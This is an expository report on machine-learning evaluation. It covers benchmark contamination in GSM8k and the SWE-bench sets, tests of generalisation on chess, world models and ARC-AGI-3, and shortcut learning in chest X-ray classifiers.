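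Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, studied eight programming models by changing their inputs in small steps that a person would ignore. They measured sensitivity as the largest fall in performance between one step and the next, on the theory that memorised answers break down suddenly. The models were less sensitive than expected on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of contamination. For Defects4J, the values were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other tests of program repair. But high sensitivity doesn't prove memorisation because, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, a model may also fail suddenly when it knows too little about the subject. Low sensitivity doesn't rule out contamination either, since a model may have trained on a question and still solve it by a general method.

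### A second test of the same kind

A more direct check is to write a new test that resembles the old one and compare the scores. In 2024, many developers reported results on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

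The new problems were meant to be as hard as the old ones from GSM8k. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data were older than GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A drop in only some models is better evidence against those models than the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test, because harder problems should have lowered the other models' scores too.

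The models with inflated scores had learned more than the answers to the test. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large showed no drop, unlike the other Mistral models. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination, so they suspect that a sufficiently strong model learns to solve such problems even if it has trained on the test.

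The researchers then calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, as we would expect if some had trained on the test. But the Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though their training data contained a few GSM8k problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it gave the test text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that information about correct solutions reached it through the reward model used in its training. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data similar to the test, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on it, which is the older problem of test-set reuse.

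### Two coding benchmarks

More recent cases come from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public programming projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault. Its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which mostly come from the original repair. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after experienced engineers had checked the problems.

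In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them faulty. Some tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

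The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A score much above 84% would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass tests that reject correct work or check for things the description doesn't mention.

Contamination can help a model pass tests that require details the problem description doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and the software version that introduced it, both of which were in public release notes.

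To look for exposure in other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the solutions and change its approach after each reply, and another model checked that it hadn't given away too much. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a problem's identification number. This shows that the models had trained on some of the material, but not how many points that added, because OpenAI published examples without the share of problems affected. The research institute Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page about how it uses the benchmark.

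OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same search had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 problems. AI agents and a researcher then confirmed faults in 200 of them, while a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken.

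If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken problems that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. The engineers found that 9.4% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro have tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. Other problems have tests that are too strict, as on SWE-bench Verified. Lax tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct a score. More problems of the same quality would not help either, because Hoeffding's inequality only limits the difference between the measured pass rate and the long-run pass rate under the same faulty tests.

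### Keeping a test new

One remedy is to keep the questions private. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GSM1k at first, promising to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. But to test a commercial model, they had to send the questions to its developer's servers. They assumed that developers don't normally train on such questions, and kept a small reserve of questions in case they were wrong. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to find faults in a test. OpenAI could examine SWE-bench Pro closely because it had the problems, the tests and the original repairs.

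Contests held after a model's training data were collected are another source of questions that the developer can't have used, but they tend to be small. With 30 problems, Hoeffding's margin for one model is about 25 points, so such a contest can only reveal large differences. The questions are also new only to models that existed before the contest, and a later contest may be harder or easier. A new problem may also closely resemble one that has been on the internet for years.

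Writing a large new test takes a lot of work. People wrote 2,108 problems for GSM1k, of which 1,375 passed the quality checks, and the researchers then removed more so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8k. For programming, OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write problems specifically for testing. Public projects have plenty of material, but their developers wrote the descriptions and tests to collaborate with one another, often after long discussions that a model never sees. OpenAI also points to GDPVal, for which experts write tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. It says this approach takes considerable resources.

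A program can easily produce new questions by putting different numbers into a template, with each version used only once. But Zhang, Da and colleagues note that these variations cover a tiny part of the possible problems. Another proposal, dynamic benchmarking, is to keep collecting questions that current models get wrong and train new models on them. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

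Hardt proposes training every model further on the same examples of the task before the test, so that models with little earlier practice can catch up. This is meant to make the ranking fair, but the scores then describe the models after this extra training, not as their developers released them. The method requires permission to train the models, which commercial developers may not give. It also seems less suited to cases like SWE-bench Verified, because practice on similar problems would not give every model the exact repairs that some have already memorised.

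## How different from the training data must a new input be?

A question that isn't in the training data can still be almost identical to one that is. If a model was trained on "Anna has 5 apples and eats 2", a correct answer about Ben eating 2 of his 5 pears shows little more than that the model isn't just matching exact questions to stored answers. The table orders new inputs roughly by how much of what the model was trained on still applies.

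| New input | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | The individual example | The source and its mix of examples |
| Surface change | Names, numbers or wording | The method of solution |
| New combination | Which familiar parts occur together | The parts and the rules that govern them |
| New rules | How the environment works | General knowledge, such as that objects persist |
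| Unsolved problem | No known answer exists for a model to copy | Known methods and results |

A change of source, such as a move to another hospital, can involve several of these at once. Even a new sample from the same distribution is hard to collect. Recht and colleagues tried to collect one for ImageNet, and accuracy fell by more than ten points, perhaps only because they had selected slightly harder photographs.

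### Changing the names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how surface changes to a problem affect models' accuracy. They turned 100 questions from GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Changing the names made little difference, but every model was less accurate when the numbers changed, if only slightly for the strongest.

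Some of the variation between versions was probably chance. A model that is right 95% of the time will typically score two points above or below that on 100 questions, and one that is right 80% of the time will vary by about four. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

The models' accuracy fell by as much as 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the questions. In one question about counting kiwis, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Adding such a remark is more than a surface change, because the solver now has to decide which numbers matter. School problems rarely include a useless number, so a model that always uses every number will do well on most of them.

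These figures come from 2024 models, so we can infer little from them about current ones. Reddy and Karmakar reworded exam questions more recently, but their results are ambiguous in the same way.

### Familiar actions in unfamiliar places

A robot can plan by trying out actions in a world model before it takes them. A world model represents the state of the robot's surroundings and how that state changes. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models can predict the effect of a familiar action in a familiar situation when the two rarely or never occurred together in training.

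The training data usually come from an expert who is pursuing a goal. Suppose a robot moves along a line with a block at 0, and the expert always steps towards the block. From 2 the expert steps left to 1, and from −2 steps right to −1. Two different models can fit these data perfectly. One moves the robot according to the action it receives, and the other always moves the robot one step closer to the block, whatever the action. If the robot at 2 steps right, the first model predicts that it will arrive at 3, and the second predicts 1. The training data include position 2 and steps to the right, but no step to the right from 2.

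Nam and colleagues give the general form of this argument. Write $z$ for the state, $a$ for the action, $T^*(z,a)$ for the true next state and $\pi(z)$ for the action that the expert takes in state $z$. The model

$$\hat T(z,a) = T^*(z, \pi(z))$$

ignores $a$ and still has zero error on everything the expert did. Zero training error therefore leaves the effects of untried actions undetermined. Further recordings of the same expert would not expose the problem, because the model would predict those perfectly too. But if two familiar actions have different effects in the same state, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, since it makes the same prediction for both.

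AnyGoal adds eight variants with new goals to four existing simulated tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T, it must reach a corner without touching the block. The researchers checked that the positions and actions in each variant, taken separately, were well within the range of the training data. They then estimated how many of the full combinations were rare.

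They trained the models only on the original tasks. A planner used each model to compare hundreds of possible action sequences and carried out one that the model predicted would end close to the goal. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column is for a model that received exact positions instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Exact positions |
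|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100 |
| Stack-T, a different final position | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Anti-goal, pushing the block away | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |

Two of the three image-based models did badly on Avoid-T, although the task only involves moving around. The planner always succeeded when it had exact positions instead of images, so the difficulty probably came from the images, which show the agent and the block in unfamiliar arrangements. But even with exact positions, the planner succeeded less often on every variant that required contact with objects than on the original task. Its success rate fell from 74.0% for inserting a peg into a slot to 16.7% for pulling it out.

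Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to what each prediction depends on. If a step to the right has the same effect everywhere in an empty space, a model that has learned this doesn't need an example from every position. The result of a push depends on where the agent touches the block, so the model needs examples of more combinations. The model can predict the outcome of a new combination correctly if each part of the prediction depends on only a few of the variables, the training data cover those variables together, and the model has learned the dependence correctly.

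The researchers also gave the models different actions in the same state and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions changed less where the expert's goal left little choice of action. We would expect this if the models had partly learned to ignore the action, though a prediction that changes little isn't necessarily wrong.

The comparison has weaknesses. Some variants are easier than the original task. DINO-WM succeeded in 60.0% of attempts to move a cube but in 88.7% of attempts at a variant where the robot arm doesn't have to touch the cube. In another variant, the gripper holds the cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces, and it is debatable whether this still combines familiar parts.

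### Chess positions that nobody plays

Nam and colleagues could compare their tasks with the training data because they had the data. Outsiders can't do this for commercial language models, so Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, instead used public records of which chess positions occur often. A position that is common in those records is probably common in the training data too.

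The researchers prepared three sets of 500 chess positions. The first set contained known openings, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. For the second set, they made ten random moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any position found in the database. The remaining positions were new but still looked somewhat like ordinary chess. For the third and most unfamiliar set, they put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and kept only positions that passed basic validity checks.

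They gave each position to the models as a line of text and asked for the best move. They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position according to Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. They capped the loss at 1,000 and scored illegal moves as 1,000 too, since an illegal move loses the game under their rules.

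The researchers tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT, along with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They ran every model with as little written reasoning as its settings allowed, and also ran GPT-5 with a moderate amount. They asked for each move in two notations. The GPT figures in the table come from one notation and the Gemini and Claude figures from the other, so small differences between the companies' models are unreliable.

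| Model | Illegal moves, known openings | Illegal moves, random play | Illegal moves, random placement | Average loss, known openings | Average loss, random play | Average loss, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
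| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Much of the average loss came from the penalty for illegal moves, but even when the researchers counted only legal moves, the GPT models without substantial reasoning played no better than random in positions with randomly placed pieces.

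The unfamiliar positions may also be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of 3.9 centipawns in the known openings and 53.7 with the randomly placed pieces, even though it never made an illegal move. Unfamiliarity could still explain the larger loss, because its training games would hardly have contained such positions either.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on the illegal moves. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who has mastered them might need more time in a strange position but shouldn't break them more often. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for a certain kind of check in an unfamiliar notation. Participants took longer than with the usual symbols, but their error rate stayed below 1%. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions from their own study.

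One rule accounts for much of the increase. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must end the attack on the next move. The player to move was in check in 54% of the randomly placed positions, 3.4% of the positions from random play and 0.4% of the known openings. In one example, White was in check and had a pawn about to become a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved a knight, but neither move ended the check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the randomly placed positions where it was in check, compared with about 1% of those where it was not.

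The three sets thus differ in which rules they test as well as in how familiar they are. A model that handled checks equally badly in all three sets would still make more illegal moves with the randomly placed pieces, so the overall figures are a poor measure of the effect of unfamiliarity alone. But checks can't explain the whole increase, since illegal moves also became more common in positions without check, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% with random placement.

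Another problem with Claude's result is that the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 40% of its answers about the randomly placed pieces reached the limit. In these answers, Claude had started to reason at length, although the researchers had told it to give a short answer in a fixed format. Excluding these answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%, but the remaining positions may have been easier.

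Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning works mainly by making better use of memorised material, because GPT-5's loss on the least familiar positions was about 16 times its loss on the most familiar ones without reasoning and about 25 times with it. But the difference between the two losses, which is how this report has defined the generalisation gap so far, fell from about 780 centipawns to about 280. Reasoning also reduced illegal moves from 65.0% to 12.4% when the pieces were placed randomly, and eliminated them in the new positions from random play. This reduction in illegal moves looks more like better use of the rules than better recall, though GPT-5 needed about five times as many tokens for the randomly placed pieces as for the known openings.

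The same objection applies to their finding that progress is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the loss fell by 70% in known openings but by only 6% with randomly placed pieces. This comparison leaves out most of the benefit of reasoning, which was a large part of what changed between those models.

### Rules that a model has to discover

Even if a chess test uses unusual positions, a model can have learned the rules in training, because they appear in many books. If someone invents a game after training has ended, the model can't have learned its rules in training and has to work them out during the test, so the test measures how well the system learns.

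François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Skill at a particular task is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training examples or built-in knowledge. A program that plays chess superbly may be unable to learn draughts. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, the one that needed more practice is less intelligent by Chollet's definition. He also wanted the test tasks to be new to the developers, who could otherwise build the solutions into the system.

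In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured this efficiency for individual rules in simple video games, such as a rule that a certain tile rotates whatever lands on it. They trained a small neural network to predict the next image in some games and then tested it on others, counting how often each rule had already applied. They scored only the cells that the rule changed, because copying the previous image would get 98.8% of all cells right.

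Before a rule had come into play, the network predicted 3.7% of the changed cells correctly. It adjusted its parameters after every move and eventually predicted about four in five of the 69 rules with at least 80% accuracy. For half of those rules, it reached that accuracy within about 80 occurrences. Without the adjustments, it reached that accuracy on only one rule in seven. When the researchers excluded a rule's occurrences from the adjustments, accuracy on that rule stayed about as low as with no adjustments at all. The network therefore seems to have learned each rule from examples of that rule, not just from adjusting to the game in general.

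People needed much less experience in such settings than earlier models did. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five leading language models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal, then asked them to fill in a hidden part of a scene, notice when the rules had changed, or reach a target. The people did substantially better than the models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the difference to how people explore and revise their beliefs.

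### One model, two scores

The games in Onoda and colleagues' experiment come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet helped to set up. Each game has several levels. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and uses the median number of actions among those who completed a level as the human baseline.

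When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the revised version of its launch paper. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on games that the foundation doesn't publish. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game, including information about the model's earlier moves.

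The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model choose which notes to carry forward. Astra used these notes to record positions, rules and plans in its own shorthand. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

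| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

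OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI has an interest in settings that favour its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that such settings can greatly affect scores.

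The first section defined the expected loss for a function that turns inputs into outputs. When a model plays a game over many turns, that function includes the harness, because the harness determines what the model receives as input. Astra's parameters are the same in both columns of the table, but the columns show results for two different functions, each with its own performance on new inputs. Astra's score on new games is therefore defined only for a specified harness.

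ARC Prize recommends the Standard harness for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter for finding out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep what it has learned from the games, but doesn't contain their solutions. Discarding most of a model's reasoning during the test would be an odd way to measure learning.

But many people wrongly compared scores from the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model, and that its own coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

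At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By ARC-AGI-3's measure, it learned new games more efficiently than the people in the test. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after those systems could solve the games. Astra's result also contradicts any general conclusion, drawn from the chess or grid-world studies, that models can't learn unfamiliar rules. Neither study included Astra.

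It is less clear that Astra is more efficient in Chollet's full sense. ARC Prize counts the actions a player takes in a game. Chollet's definition also accounts for earlier experience and built-in knowledge, and a language model's training contains far more text than anyone could read. The 25 public games also show developers what kind of game to expect, so they could generate many similar ones for training. The hidden games, though new, would then resemble games the model had trained on. People have played other games too, so the comparison needs an estimate of useful past experience on both sides.

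ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and have fixed rules, definite goals, and no randomness.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems give the strongest protection against copied answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several long-standing mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this conjecture, if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, it contains a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. If the proof is correct, the model can't have copied it from a published solution, because none was known.

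A problem is sometimes listed as unsolved only because the person who compiled the list didn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed them as open, replied that the model had found existing papers that he had missed. Finding those papers was useful, but it is evidence of search ability rather than of performance on new inputs.

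Even a new solution to an open mathematical problem may be close to existing work. Mathematicians publish partial results, special cases and methods that almost succeed, and the problems that models solve first are likely to be those that need little beyond this work. Solving such a problem still takes more than recalling an answer, since people who knew the same literature hadn't solved it.

One solved problem also doesn't give a success rate. If a developer tries a model on 500 open problems and announces the two it solves, the proofs are as valid as if the developer had tried only those two, but the success rate is 0.4% instead of 100%. Estimating how often a model will succeed requires choosing the problems in advance and reporting every attempt. The estimate then applies to problems chosen in the same way, and there is no natural pool of open problems to sample at random.

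### What a failure shows

A verified proof shows that a system could solve a problem, but a failure is harder to interpret because the system may have failed for reasons that have little to do with how new the problem is. A 2025 argument about large puzzles centered on this difficulty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write out long reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero on all four puzzles. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Shojaee and colleagues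 took these results as evidence that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply, appeared within days. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the language model Claude Opus and later said he had meant it as a joke, but two of its objections are easy to check.

The Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to list them all. If each move takes about ten tokens, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves. That is enough for 12 disks, which need 4,095 moves, but not for 13, which need 8,191. Even a model that had learned the method perfectly would fail with 13 disks. But the limit can't explain the whole collapse, since the models already failed with about ten disks.

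The reply also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. These cases don't measure the models' ability to find a solution.

A small chance of error at each step can also add up over a long answer. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes the 1,023 moves for ten disks with probability $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%. For 12 disks the probability is under 2%. Accuracy on whole solutions can therefore collapse as disks are added, even if the model is equally reliable on every move at every size. A person with the same error rate who didn't check their work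 would fail just as often.

Lawsen reported that models could write a short program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. This shows that the length of the list was part of the problem, but it isn't good evidence of generalisation, because the program is a standard textbook example. It is still unclear why the models shortened their reasoning when they had room to continue. The dispute does show that making a puzzle larger is a poor way to test a model on something new. A larger tower needs the same rule many more times, and a model that knows the rule may still fail to carry it out.

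The illegal chess moves are harder to explain this way, since each answer needed only one move. Even in that test, an output limit cut off many of Claude's answers. On ARC-AGI-3, much of the apparent inability to learn new rules disappeared when the harness preserved the model's reasoning. A failure is better evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule if the failure persists when the model has enough output space, memory and time, and if the model succeeds on familiar problems of equal length and difficulty.

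### Measuring the distance

When the training data are secret, outsiders can only estimate how different a question is from anything in them. Pleiss and colleagues estimated how familiar a position was by counting how often it occurred in a database of games. This count is a sensible guide, but it doesn't show whether the position was in any model's training data.

They argue that mistakes in this estimate would make the effect of familiarity look smaller than it is. The models would do better on the strange positions if some of them were in the training data, and worse on the known openings if some of those were missing. Both errors would bring the two scores closer together, provided that training on a position never makes a model worse at it. The argument doesn't cover differences in difficulty, which could separate the scores even if both sets were equally familiar.

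Researchers can avoid the secrecy by training their own models on known data, but they can't afford to train models as large as the commercial ones. Even full disclosure wouldn't settle the question, because any measure of distance depends on which differences count. In Avoid-T, each position and each action was familiar, but the combinations and some of the resulting images were new, so the same input was close to the training data by one measure and far from it by another. Similarly, a board with randomly placed pieces poses no new problem of legality for a chess program that checks the rules directly, but it may be further from the training data than any real game for a model that relies on typical arrangements.

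This uncertainty is most serious when a model does equally well on both sets of questions. It may have learned a rule that covers both, or the supposedly new questions may have been as close to its training data as the old ones.

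## Can a model do well on new inputs by relying on the wrong relationship?

Suppose staff at a hospital attach a small metal marker to some patients before taking an X-ray. The marker appears on 95% of scans that show a certain disease and on 5% of healthy scans, and there are as many diseased scans as healthy ones. A model that answers "disease" when it finds a marker and "healthy" otherwise will be right on 95% of new scans from this hospital, even if all the recorded answers are correct. At another hospital, where half of the patients in each group have the marker, the same model will be right only 50% of the time.

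The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in data where the feature and the answer are no longer linked.

Training can favour a shortcut even when the scans contain a more reliable sign of the disease. Suppose the lungs show a genuine sign that gives the right answer 85% of the time at both hospitals, while the marker is right 95% of the time at the original hospital. If their errors are independent, the marker is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree there, so the most accurate rule for that hospital always follows the marker. A developer who chose this rule over the genuine sign because of its higher test score would gain 10 percentage points at the original hospital and lose 35 at the other.

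The 95% figure also doesn't show that the model misses every diseased patient without a marker. If staff use markers for patients they already suspect of being ill, the model misses the patients who most need a second opinion.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something similar in real scans. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai scans, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans and 1.0% of the Indiana scans. They trained a neural network on scans from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on scans of other patients from those two places and on the Indiana scans.

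They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.931 on new scans from Mount Sinai and NIH together, and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

The network's AUC was also higher on the combined test set than on the scans from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or NIH alone (0.733). Knowing which hospital a scan came from doesn't help to rank scans from the same hospital, but it helps a great deal in the combined data, where about 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

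A second network, trained to identify a scan's source from the image, was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH scan were enough by themselves to identify the source.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

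| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new scans from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on scans from Indiana as on new scans from its own sources. The more the rates differed, the better it did on new scans from its own sources, but it did not improve on those from Indiana.

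The experiment gives much stronger evidence that a shortcut inflates the test score than that it does harm elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so each of its AUCs is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. In the main comparison, the network trained on both sources had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), but it would have been a mistake to expect its test score of 0.931 there. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since Mount Sinai scans were labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

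The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network correctly classified all 6,254 portable scans by whether they came from a ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed.

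### COVID-19 scans

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive scans from one source and negative scans from another. A network can get a perfect score on such data by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this set-up with 408 positive scans, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative scans from NIH. Their networks did well on held-out scans from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Valencia, Spain.

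The researchers then trained networks on the Valencian scans, where the positives and negatives came from the same region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but these networks also did well on their own source and poorly on the other. Simpler models showed the same drop. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencian scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of "positive" were not the main cause.

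To find out what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues changed one feature of a scan at a time. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative scan, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one about a millionfold. Moving the shoulders in a negative scan to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive scans, raised the odds about 700-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures come from individual scans, so they don't measure how much the markers or shoulders contributed to the overall score. But neither change affected the lungs, so the networks were responding strongly to something irrelevant.

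A test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. The difference in how patients were positioned, for example, appeared in both data sets. If more men than women at both hospitals have COVID-19, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do better than chance at both without detecting the disease. The performance that remained on the Valencia data may therefore also have come partly from shortcuts.

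Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a detector. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* described classifiers that each test for one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative scans in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the classifiers were not designed to detect. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still named shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic had found a lack of clinically viable models. It warned that adding more data does not necessarily help, and presented software that flags suspicious scans for people to check.

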